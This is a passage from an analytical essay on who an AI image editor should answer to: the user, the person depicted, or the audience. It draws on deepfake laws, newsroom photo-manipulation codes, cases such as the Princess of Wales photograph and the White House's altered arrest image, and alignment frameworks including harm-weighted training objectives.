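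People's comments to each other are less uniform than their survey answers. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Many replies offered support or moral reflection, while others played down the harm or marvelled at the technology. These mixed reactions don't give a user grounds to presume consent to a sexual edit.

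### Laws on making and laws on sharing

Legislators first acted mainly against sharing sexual deepfakes, but a growing number now also outlaw making them. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone in England and Wales who deliberately makes or requests an intimate image of someone else commits an offence unless that person consented or the accused reasonably believed that they had. The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image or threaten to. A user who edits a photograph to undress a colleague and keeps the result on a laptop therefore commits an offence in London but not under the American act, although some US states have their own laws against making such images.

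The maximum prison terms show how differently legislators rate the two acts:

| Jurisdiction | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1 year | 2 years |
| Texas | 1 year | 1 year |
| Victoria, Australia | 3 years | 3 years |
| Australia, federal law | No separate offence | 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made or altered it |
| United States, Take It Down Act | Not covered | 2 years |
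| Canada, intimate-image offence | Not covered | 10 years |

South Korea has gone further than any of these. Making a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. The second penalty is hard to reconcile with the milder view that some of Brigham and colleagues' respondents took of people who only seek out such material.

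A ban on sharing fits the harms that Rini and Cohen describe, and police can usually find the evidence because somebody has posted the picture. But the ban applies only after other people have seen it. The depicted person then has to get the picture removed, and research cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that platforms' reporting processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective. A ban on making the picture applies before anyone else sees it. That ban is harder to enforce, because a picture on a private laptop leaves few traces, and it punishes something that Story and Jenkins suspect is not inherently wrong. A legislator who agreed with them could still defend it, like a speed limit, as a rule against creating a serious risk.

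These offences apply mainly to users. A user may know whether the colleague agreed, so it makes sense to ask whether the user reasonably believed so. A provider has no direct knowledge of this and needs a different standard. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has included a ban aimed at AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery. How the ban applies to a provider depends largely on whether it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This standard is more lenient than Minnesota's law, which does not take a provider's efforts into account, and closer to the safe harbour that xAI wanted. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but its minimum standards do not cover making them.

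Nearly all of these rules cover only sexual pictures, so they would not have helped Levy Armstrong. Räsänen (2026) questions that limit in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, arguing that people who think it permissible to sell sexual pictures of oneself online cannot consistently hold that sexual deepfakes are worse than other deepfakes. One possible reply is that consent matters more in sexual matters, as most people think it does for sexual touching compared with other touching. But even if Räsänen is right, legislators could just as well conclude that they have neglected other deepfakes as that sexual deepfakes matter less than people think.

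Denmark's proposal would partly correct this. It would amend copyright law to give people rights over their voices and images in AI-generated deepfakes, which makes it the closest legal counterpart to de Ruiter's right. It was still a proposal when Bailie described it in August 2026, and critics disputed whether copyright was the right framework and whether Denmark needed the new rights at all. One reason for caution is that people routinely sign copyright away. A right over one's face would protect people poorly if a social network could acquire it through its terms of use. Benn argues that clicking "accept" on a website's terms is rarely consent in any serious sense, and that nobody can give blanket consent to future sexual images of themselves.

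### Children who never used the tool

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, ran photographs of clothed female classmates through a commercial nudification app. The fake nudes spread through the students' group chats. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use the case to show the limits of safety measures that apply to the user. The girls never opened the app, so parental controls on their phones and warnings on its screens could not have protected them. A strict age check might have stopped their classmates, but not an adult with the same photographs. Jiao and colleagues conclude that protection must operate when the system generates the picture and should include verifying the depicted person's consent.

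The case is one of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed somebody under 18 or plausibly could have. The researchers drew them from three public databases and recorded the main harm to the child in each. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. These counts cover chatbots and other systems as well as image tools. Jiao and colleagues stress that they also reflect what journalists and regulators notice. A slowly developing dependence on a chatbot gets less coverage than fake nudes at a school, so the counts don't measure how often each harm happens. The point about Almendralejo rests instead on who used the app and who appeared in the pictures.

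One of the study's recommendations is to disable photorealistic editing of real people by default for users who are minors. That could prevent some cases between classmates, but the researchers acknowledge that it is limited because it depends on the age of the user, not of the person in the photograph.

Consent cannot excuse a sexual edit of a child. Children cannot consent, and Benn argues that their parents cannot consent for them, even though parents may agree to invasive surgery on a child's behalf. A provider therefore has no reason to ask whether anyone agreed. For most other edits, such as removing red-eye from a toddler's birthday picture, a parent's agreement seems enough.

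### Where consent is hard to apply

Under De Ruiter's test, the maker needs the person's consent, or at least no known, foreseeable or probable disapproval. This is more workable than requiring explicit consent for every alteration, which would be absurd. Benn notes that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. If a friend blinked in a group photograph, De Ruiter's test lets a user open the friend's eyes without asking first. Kirkpatrick's stricter account has more trouble allowing this edit, because the editor would be using the friend's face as raw material for a look the friend never gave the camera.

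In a group photograph, the people whose disapproval counts are those whom the edited picture portrays differently, even if the edit does not change their faces or bodies. Suppose a user edits a picture of five friends in a pub, replacing the wall behind them with a far-right rally. Their faces are unchanged, but all five now appear to be doing something they did not do. Benn makes a similar point about context, noting that an ordinary beach photograph can become pornography when somebody places it on a hard-core site.

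The view is hardest to defend when the person depicted is a public figure. Kirkpatrick allows an animator to draw a crude caricature of a politician, but holds that no watermark or disclaimer makes an unauthorised deepfake acceptable. It seems to follow that a satirist may draw two governors as sumo wrestlers but may not generate a photorealistic version, even if it is clearly labelled. De Ruiter's right has much the same result if the governors would object. A defender could accept this restriction on satirists, but it seems more reasonable to admit that the public's interest in mocking its rulers can sometimes outweigh a ruler's claim over a picture, at least when the picture is not sexual. The claim is then no longer a veto, and somebody has to decide when it is outweighed.

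Because the dead cannot object, de Ruiter proposes asking their next of kin, who are best placed to know what they would have wanted. Salvador Dalí left no surviving relatives, so a museum in Florida obtained permission from the Dalí Foundation before using a deepfake of him to greet visitors. The actor Robin Williams left instructions barring commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. De Ruiter acknowledges that relatives are less reliable guides when there is money to be made. An AI editor also cannot identify the relatives of the person in an old photograph, though a user who wants to restore a picture of a grandmother is usually one of them.

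Removing a stranger from a holiday picture is easier to justify, because the result does not portray the stranger at all. For the same reason, these arguments offer little to people who mind being removed. If a company edited one of its founders out of an early team photograph and hung the result in its lobby, the founder would object that visitors will take it as a record of who was there, even though it does not show the founder in a false or degrading way.

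## The case for the audience and the rules of newsrooms

Visitors to that lobby also have a complaint, because the team photograph misinforms them about who started the company. People who put the audience first hold that viewers have a claim not to be misled by a picture that looks like a record, even if nobody in the picture minds. Viewers trust a photograph more than a painting because they assume that a camera recorded what was in front of it, so a realistic edit can mislead them.

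News photographers have spent decades working out what this claim requires in practice. World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, written for entrants to a yearly photojournalism contest, states the aim: "We do not want prize-winning photographs to mislead the audience."

### From the darkroom to generative AI

In 1990 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, was moving its pictures from chemical darkrooms to computers. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent the staff a one-page policy that Nieman Reports has reprinted. Alabiso wrote that the questions might be new but "the answers all come from old values". Photographers could still crop, tone, and burn or dodge (darken or lighten part of a print), and they could remove dust and scratches. They could never change the content, and any abnormal colour or tone had to be disclosed in the caption.

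The Associated Press's current code, *Telling the Story*, keeps these rules and adds some stricter ones. Photographers may not blur a background or remove red-eye. The red-eye rule is surprising, because the flash causes the redness and removing it would make the picture more faithful to the person. AP evidently would rather keep a flaw the camera recorded than let someone correct it afterward. The agency has extended the old rule to generative AI, which staff may not use to add or subtract any element of a photo, as Barrett explained in *Standards around generative AI*.

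Reuters' 2011 handbook went through Photoshop tool by tool, and allowed the cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture over another, only for removing dust. By 2016, its *Handbook of Journalism* had shortened these rules to a ban on additions, deletions and misleading toning, plus four permitted adjustments. Alessandra Galloni, the agency's editor-in-chief, has since told a conference covered by Press Gazette that Reuters does not use AI to generate pictures or video.

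Agence France-Presse (AFP) photographers must not doctor images or alter their subject matter, according to the extract in WACC's *AFP Editorial Standards and Best Practices* (2018). AFP's standards editor, Wishart, writes in *AI generates fresh challenges for journalists* that the agency also publishes nothing that generative AI has directly created.

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) represents photojournalists in the United States. Its code prohibits manipulation that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects", a phrase that covers both the audience and the person depicted. The association lists specific forbidden edits in its contest rules.

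World Press Photo first wrote a rule on manipulation in 2009, when it told entrants to stay within "accepted industry standards". Campbell (2014) pointed out in *Integrity of the Image* that nobody had researched whether such standards existed. The contest's rules for 2026, in *What counts as manipulation*, rely much less on custom.

| Organisation | Allows | Forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Cropping, dodging and burning, conversion to greyscale, removal of dust and scratches, normal toning | Altering any element, toning that substantially changes the scene, blurring backgrounds, removing red-eye |
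| Reuters, 2016 rules | Minor brightness, contrast and colour-balance corrections, straightening a horizon, cropping that loses nothing of journalistic value | Additions, deletions, toning that disguises elements or changes the context, flipping a picture |
| AFP | Its guiding principles list no techniques | Doctoring images, altering subject matter, staging |
| NPPA, contest rules | Normal toning, correcting the camera's colour errors, removing dust | Adding, moving or removing people or objects, turning a grey sky blue, extending the canvas |
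| World Press Photo, 2026 | Cropping out extraneous details, colour changes that leave the content alone, greyscale, limited noise removal | Adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects, large shifts of hue, generative fill, AI enlargement |

### What the codes have in common

All these organisations forbid changes to content, and those that list permitted techniques allow tonal adjustments within limits. The size of the change matters little. AP and World Press Photo both permit conversion to greyscale, which removes every colour, but World Press Photo would exclude an entry for cloning out a coffee cup, which alters a tiny fraction of the pixels.

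The best explanation is that viewers can allow for some changes and not for others. They can see that a black-and-white photograph has lost its colours, and they know that the street continued beyond the edges of the picture, but they cannot see that a cup has been removed. The codes therefore permit the changes that leave viewers with true beliefs about what the camera recorded, and the distinction between tone and content is a convenient way to approximate this standard.

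It is only an approximation, because a strong enough tonal adjustment changes the content. A photographer who darkens a doorway until nobody can see the man standing in it has in effect erased him. Reuters dealt with this in 2011 by telling photographers who darkened a shadow to keep visible everything that showed in the raw file, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor. At the 2015 World Press Photo contest, the organisers compared the remaining entries with their raw files and disqualified 20 percent of those in the second-to-last round, according to The Verge's *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015). The jury's chair, Michele McNally of The New York Times, said that some photographers had made areas so black that entire objects vanished.

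World Press Photo's organisers still exclude an entry themselves if somebody has added or removed something, but they refer heavy toning to the jury. This makes sense because whether a person has been removed is a matter of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about how much darkening is too much.

AI tools for enlarging and cleaning pictures are harder to classify. An AI enlarger turns a small, soft picture into a large, sharp one by inventing plausible detail. The photographer may only want a bigger file, but a face across the street might gain eyelashes and a definite expression that the sensor never recorded. World Press Photo bans these enlargers, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI.

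Noise removal smooths out the random speckle in pictures taken in poor light. An AI tool that does this also has to estimate what lay under the speckle, so it differs from an enlarger mainly in how much it invents. World Press Photo permits it up to a point that the organisers and jury decide. Reuters discouraged outside noise-reduction software in 2011 but let chief photographers approve it. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* bans AI-based post-production from editorial pictures, except for conventional retouching of staged portraits. Banning a type of tool is easier than judging each picture, but it also rules out some adjustments that would mislead nobody.

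### The protest photograph under newsroom rules

Correcting the exposure of the colleague's photograph with a brightness slider would satisfy any of these codes. But most AI editors regenerate the whole picture, so a request to brighten the scene may also alter the lettering on a placard or a face in the crowd without the user knowing. To apply the newsroom test, a provider would therefore have to compare the edited picture with the original rather than rely on the wording of the request.

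The codes forbid erasing the bystander, but since the bystander is at the edge of the frame, a photographer could probably crop the figure out, provided the crop met Reuters' condition of removing nothing of journalistic value. Both edits remove the bystander, but the crop shows nothing false about the part of the street that remains. Erasing the figure leaves a patch of invented pavement, from which viewers will conclude that nobody was standing there. If the bystander was a police officer with a raised baton, Reuters' condition would rule out the crop as well.

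Making the colleague weep and putting the colleague in swimwear also break the rule against adding or removing content, as erasing the bystander does. World Press Photo excludes an entry for a removed shadow just as it does for a removed person. A contest can treat all such edits alike because the entrant loses only a chance at a prize, but the rule is a less satisfactory guide for an image editor. Most people would consider the swimwear edit far worse than erasing the bystander because of its effect on the colleague, which the distinction between tone and content does not account for.

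Photojournalists have separate rules to protect the people they photograph. The NPPA's code calls for treating subjects with respect and dignity, and permits intrusion on private grief only when the public has an overriding need to see it. An unaltered picture of a weeping mother can break that rule. So photojournalists, who have long experience of serving an audience, have not tried to derive what they owe the people in their pictures from what they owe viewers.

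### Original files, kill notices and dismissals

Photo contests check whether entrants follow these rules. Since 2014, World Press Photo has required original camera files from everyone whose work reaches the second-to-last round. Entrants have 24 hours to answer any technical question from its forensic experts. NPPA judges can also demand the picture as the camera recorded it.

In 2015, Reuters tried to prevent manipulation at an earlier stage by telling freelancers to send only pictures that the camera had originally saved as JPEGs, a compressed format, and not pictures processed from raw files (The Baron, *Reuters bans raw photo formats*, 2015). Raw files can be adjusted more, which creates more opportunity for manipulation but also allows better-looking pictures. The Verge called the ban drastic for that second reason.

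When an altered picture gets through, the agency withdraws it. At the picture agency Imagn Images, according to its *Ethics Policy*, staff delete the file and send clients a "kill notice." Reuters went further in 2006 with the freelance photographer Adnan Hajj, who had altered a picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli attack. Editors then found a second altered picture, in which an Israeli jet released three flares where the original showed one. Reuters stopped accepting Hajj's work and withdrew all of it from its database. Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor interviewed in Utah Public Radio's *Reuters retracts altered Beirut photo* (2006), believed that Hajj had wanted to improve the picture, not make a political statement. Whatever his motive, the second picture would have misled viewers about how many flares the jet released.

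Photographers can also lose their livelihoods. AP cut its ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelancer who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize, because he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian rebel, J-Source reported. Removing the camera didn't change what viewers could learn about the rebel, so the penalty seems harsh. But AP's clients cannot inspect every file they receive, so they can rely on the agency's pictures only if its photographers know that they will lose their job for even a trivial deletion. Reuters has given itself more discretion over the years. Under its older handbooks, materially altering a picture would lead to dismissal, whereas its *Standards & Values* warns of disciplinary measures that may include dismissal.

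An AI provider can impose only one of these sanctions, closing an account. But unlike a contest jury, it does not have to ask anyone for the file, because it has both the original and the edited picture at the moment of editing.

### The Princess of Wales and her children

On March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since abdominal surgery, and rumours about her health were circulating. AFP and other agencies removed it from their services the same day after finding signs of manipulation. The next day the princess apologised and said she had edited it, according to AFP reports carried by NDTV.

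The agencies withdrew the picture because its editing exceeded what they accept. One visible sign of the editing was a misaligned patch on her daughter's sleeve. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* explains that the withdrawal did not mean the picture was fake or made by AI.

The case is useful because only the audience had a grievance. The princess was both the user and one of the people depicted, and the edits demeaned neither her nor her children. The agencies thought the audience's grievance was reason enough to withdraw the photo.

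Many people were looking at the picture for evidence of whether someone was recovering from surgery. The altered sleeve had no bearing on that, but once viewers knew that somebody had altered one part of the picture, they couldn't tell which other parts to trust. The agencies' strictness also did harm, because their withdrawal of the picture set off more speculation. A note describing the edits, released with the original, would probably have served viewers better than either the silent edit or the sudden withdrawal.

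### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The White House's altered picture of Levy Armstrong, unlike the princess's picture, wronged both the person shown and the audience. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted the unaltered version on X on the morning of January 22, 2026. About half an hour later, the White House's official account posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying, without disclosing the change. In text on the image, it called her a "far-left agitator" and announced her arrest.

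Kaelan Dorr, the communications official who defended the picture as a meme, did not deny the change or correct the post. Levy Armstrong responded with her husband's video of the arrest. Brook and Raza reported that in the video, an agent films her and, when she objects, assures her that the footage will not go on Twitter and that they do not want to create a false narrative.

The tears gave the audience a false report of a news event, which might change how Levy Armstrong's supporters and opponents judged her. An official account that announces an arrest presents what it posts as fact. Viewers could discover the change by comparing the image with the original, which Noem had already published. World Press Photo collects camera files to allow the same comparison. Without the original, viewers would have had to rely on the husband's video, and many people who are arrested have nobody filming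 for them.

Calling the picture a meme is a weaker defence because it looked like a photograph. AP lets its designers combine parts of photographs into graphics, but the result "must clearly be a graphic" and must not look like a photograph. A cartoon of Levy Armstrong sobbing would have met that condition. A provider that enforced only the audience's rule would therefore have stopped the false report but still helped the White House to mock her with a cartoon.

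### Users who promise nothing

Newsroom codes bind people who offer their pictures as a record. Subscribers pay AP for that record, and its photographers accept its rules as a condition of the job. Someone posting holiday pictures has not agreed to any such rules. Even a news photographer may brighten the sky and erase the tourists in a picture for the living-room wall. If the duty to follow these rules comes from promising a record, most users of an image editor seem to have no such duty.

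That argument goes too far, because people who have made no promise can still deceive. A passer-by who tells a motorist that a flooded road is safe does wrong, even without belonging to any profession. On social networks, a stranger's picture of a protest also appears beside a news agency's, and viewers may not notice which source made a promise.

A professional's promise of an unaltered record affects how much viewers can demand. The professional can reasonably accept a ban on every content change, because that record is what they are selling. If the same ban applied to everyone, a couple couldn't remove a stranger from their wedding picture, even if no viewer would have cared. A duty to disclose edits would restrict users less and still address the deception.

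Newsrooms disagree about whether disclosure is enough. The German news agency dpa does not distribute news photographs or videos generated or manipulated with AI, and it includes this rule in its contracts with regular suppliers. Poynter's (2025) model policy for newsrooms is more permissive. It prohibits using AI to alter real people or events "unless clearly labeled and editorially justified".

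Outside journalism, California's Assembly Bill 723 has, since January 1, 2026, required estate agents who advertise a home with a digitally altered picture to disclose the alteration conspicuously and give buyers access to the original. The law exempts cropping, straightening, and corrections of lighting, exposure and colour that do not change how the picture represents the property. It covers added furniture, a different floor and the removal of a utility pole visible from the garden. Whether an edit changes a picture's content depends on what viewers use the picture to find out. The law therefore also covers changes to the paint colour of a wall, even though it exempts some colour corrections, because buyers want to know what colour the wall is.

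Scientific journals restrict image edits for much the same reason as news agencies, but more strictly. The Journal of Cell Biology, which began screening accepted papers for manipulated images in 2002, tells researchers not to enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature. They may adjust brightness and contrast only across the whole image, and only if nothing in the original disappears. So a biologist could not darken or lighten just one corner of a picture, though AP's photographers may. The stricter rule is reasonable because a faint mark in the corner of a microscope image may be the finding, while a slightly darker sky in a news photograph does not change the news.

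Like news photographers, estate agents and biologists produce pictures that other people rely on to make decisions and cannot easily check. Because their roles are known, the law or a journal can impose the duty on them directly. The provider of a general-purpose image editor does not know whether a user is selling a house or decorating a bedroom. It could ask, though a dishonest agent would lie, or it could record every realistic content change in the image file. Such a record would hardly affect the couple with the wedding picture, since it would not show in the print.

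### Whether the picture or the caption deceives

Some people object that a picture deceives only through the way someone presents it, so the blame belongs to that person and not to the provider. For example, a genuine photograph of an old flood misleads people when somebody posts it as today's news, while a framed print of the protest misleads nobody, even with the bystander removed.

News organisations accept much of this. Reuters tells its journalists not to put a photograph of an ordinary customer leaving a bank above a caption about fraud at banks, because readers will suspect the customer. AP avoids generic pictures that could link the people in them to crimes. In both cases the photograph is genuine and the harm comes from the context. No restriction on image editors would prevent that harm, so a provider can protect the audience from at most one kind of deception.

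But the codes do not let photographers alter news pictures just because the captions are honest. One good reason is that captions get lost. Someone can save the picture and repost it without the caption, which leaves the invented tears unexplained. False captions are also easier to correct than altered pictures. A reader who doubts the flood caption can find the picture's date by looking for earlier copies, but checking the tears requires the original, which often only the user and the provider have ever had.

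The objection succeeds against refusing to remove a bystander, because the provider would be blocking a harmless edit on the chance that someone might misuse it later. It is weaker against refusing to add tears, since a realistic picture of an identifiable protester crying has fewer innocent uses, though a consenting actor or a satirist might have one. It has hardly any force against requiring the provider to mark the edit, because if viewers are deceived by a lack of context, a mark that travels with the picture restores some of it.

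## The case for weighing every affected interest

Marking a file as AI-edited barely burdens the user, so a provider can do this for viewers without wronging anybody. Satire of a governor is harder, because the provider has to put either the satirist's interests or the governor's first.

No party's interests seem to deserve priority every time. On the fourth view, nobody has a general veto, and the editor should follow terms that the user, the depicted person and the audience could all accept. People who hold this view disagree about how to find those terms, and about whether enough benefit to some people can ever justify a serious harm to one person.

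### Terms that everyone could accept

The case starts from an argument by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and many colleagues, treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. An image editor would favour the user at society's expense if it added tears to an arrest photograph without disclosing the change. It would also be misaligned if it refused to brighten a holiday picture in case the result misled somebody, because it would then disproportionately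 favour society over the user.

"Society" is a broad category for image edits because it groups the person depicted with everyone who sees the result. Their interests can conflict, as when a protester agrees to have fake tears added to a photo that could mislead viewers.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea further in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject the views that AI should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both leave too much undecided when a system affects several parties. In a University of Oxford talk, Gabriel added that neither view takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people they affect. A provider cannot justify the swimwear picture to the colleague by saying that the user asked for it and raters thought it looked good. Gabriel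 and Keeling would instead align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

In an earlier paper, Gabriel considered three candidates for a fair process: building on values that people in different cultures already share, such as human rights; combining people's views by something like a vote; and choosing behind a veil of ignorance. The last is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing which position in society they will occupy. For an image editor, they would not know whether they would be the user, the stranger in the photograph or somebody who sees it later.

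Most people behind this veil would let users correct a photo's exposure but stop them from editing colleagues into swimwear, since the user would lose only a little amusement and the colleague could lose a great deal. The veil is less help with satire, and it doesn't settle how cautious the choosers should be. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would pick the rules with the highest average welfare, because each was equally likely to be anyone. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. An editor that mildly pleases a million people but ruins one person's life might be acceptable under Harsanyi's approach but not under Rawls's.

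### Counting preferences or agreeing on standards

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) approach the problem through social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, as in voting. Developers already do this when they pool raters' comparisons, usually without asking whether their method is a good one. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose who gives feedback, what form it takes, and which rule to use to combine it.

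A comparison between two images records which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 100 people compare a mocking edit with the untouched photograph. Eighty find the edit mildly funny and prefer it, and 20 are appalled. The Bradley-Terry formula converts an 80 percent preference into a lead of about 1.4 points for the edit, and the lead would be the same if the 20 had merely been bored. Adding the depicted person to the pool would therefore achieve little, because one more vote against the edit hardly changes the total.

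*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that even a better voting rule would count the wrong thing, because preferences leave out the reasons behind them and some values may have no common scale on which to add them up. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people with a stake in that role. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) places this proposal in the tradition of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judged rules by whether anybody could reasonably reject them.

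This approach explains why newsroom rules seem right in newsrooms but silly elsewhere. The Associated Press's ban on removing red-eye suits a news agency, but a company that sells software for family albums would have no reason to adopt it. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose editor, which people use for news, family albums and everything else. The history of such standards is also not entirely encouraging, because photographers, rather than the people they photographed, wrote most of the rules of photography.

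The two proposals differ less if people vote on rules rather than on individual pictures. A voter deciding whether editors may undress strangers in pictures has to consider that somebody might do it to them. The remaining dispute is whether a majority that accepts this risk may impose it on those who object.

Another way to protect that minority is to separate claims from wishes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is something owed to a person, not just a benefit they would enjoy. The colleague is owed protection from being sexualised, but it is hard to see who owes the user the swimwear picture they want. On that reading, only the colleague has a claim, so the provider has no competing claim to weigh against it.

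The talk also defends adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. When a scarce good such as a job cannot be divided, a lottery gives people with weaker claims a chance. Randomness makes little sense for an image editor, because the colleague would still be treated unfairly if the editor produced the swimwear picture only one time in twenty.

Philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that any current method can settle contested moral questions. According to MINT Research's summary of their 2025 paper, they examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. They concluded that when people reasonably disagree about morality, all three methods lack both adequate evidence for their answers and political legitimacy. This is a serious problem for satire and memorial portraits of the dead, but less so for undressing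 classmates, which hardly anybody defends. A provider cannot avoid the problem by waiting for agreement, because refusing a disputed edit also favours one side.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank outsiders

AI companies have already had to write down some ranking of these interests. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

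Both phrases cover the person in a photograph but do not give that person equal standing. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, meaning the intent of the people giving instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. One rule, on controlling side effects, moved down from the level that nobody outside OpenAI can override to one that users can. Mowshowitz regretted the change but relayed an AI model's view that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

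The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) shows how these levels affect outsiders. Users could not override the rule protecting people's private information, and OpenAI described a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. The rule against gratuitous abuse was weaker, because an explicit instruction could set it aside if no other principle forbade the result. OpenAI's example is a short, balding computer science professor who asks to be roasted. The exception works there because the professor is waiving their own protection, whereas a user who asks for a humiliating picture of a colleague is waiving the colleague's.

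In the same version, OpenAI told models to assume that users had the rights to any content they supplied for translation, summary or similar work. It reasoned that transforming something adds little risk if the user already has it. This is sensible for text but much less so for photographs, because an edit can create a picture the user didn't have, such as one of a colleague weeping at a protest. The rule barred models from adding new disallowed content, so it never permitted sexual edits. But the assumption about rights shows how much a general rulebook has to rely on the user's word.

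OpenAI has a principled reason for not asking models to weigh everybody's good. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, but a fixed ranking doesn't avoid it, because somebody at OpenAI still had to decide that users may override the rule on abuse but not the one on privacy.

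In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for more weighing. Claude follows the instructions of its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users, but it should also consider the interests and wellbeing of everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. When deciding whether to help with something risky, Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. This weighing does not apply to a short list of hard constraints, which includes a ban on sexual material involving children.

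Anthropic's text is closer to the fourth view, though under it the model should be considerate towards outsiders without giving them a say. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks OpenAI's revision widened the difference. For the colleague, the practical difference is predictability. A reader can often work out in advance which protections a user may remove under OpenAI's scheme, whereas much depends on the model's judgement in the particular case under Anthropic's.

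### Putting a weight on harm

An image editor trained against a score needs something more exact than either document. The simplest way to include outsiders is a weighted objective:

$$S(x,y) = U(x,y) - w_d\,H_d(x,y) - w_a\,H_a(x,y)$$

As before, $x$ is the request and $y$ a possible edit. $U$ is the reward to the user, $H_d$ the harm to the depicted person and $H_a$ the harm to the audience. The weights $w_d$ and $w_a$ set how much those harms count. A refusal scores zero, so the editor should make an edit only if the edit scores above zero.

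Suppose the swimwear edit gives the user a reward of 2 and causes the colleague a harm of 5. Its score is $2 - 5w_d$, so the editor makes the edit whenever $w_d$ is below 0.4. The table also uses invented numbers for the protest photograph and assumes that a label on the swimwear picture prevents any deception.

| Request | Reward to user | Harm to colleague | Harm to audience | Score, both weights 0.3 | Score, both weights 0.5 |
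|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the exposure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the bystander | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Add tears | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Add tears, colleague agrees | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Swimwear, labelled | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The editor carries out all five requests with weights of 0.3 and refuses two of them with weights of 0.5. In both cases it adds the tears that the colleague agreed to, although they deceive viewers just as much as the unwanted tears do. The unwanted tears score lower than the swimwear because they cause two moderate harms that add up to 6, while the swimwear causes a single grave harm of 5. Anyone who thinks the swimwear picture is worse would have to change the numbers or stop adding up harms to different people.

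The threshold of 0.4 also applies only if the editor always chooses the better-scoring option. Preference training that penalizes drift from the old editor changes probabilities more gradually. Suppose an editor starts out equally likely to make the swimwear edit or refuse it, and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1. With a harm weight of 0.5, just above the moral break-even point, the ideal trained editor still makes the picture about 38 percent of the time, which is more often than a developer would expect. Reducing that to one time in a thousand requires a harm weight of about 1.8.

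### A cap on average harm

Developers can avoid choosing the weight directly by choosing a tolerable level of harm instead. If $H$ is the total harm from an edit and $c$ is the cap, the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[U] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H] \le c$$

The editor $\pi$ should earn the highest average reward it can while keeping average harm at or below $c$. The usual way to enforce such a cap is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda$ that works as a price on harm:

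$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[H] - c\big) \Big)$$

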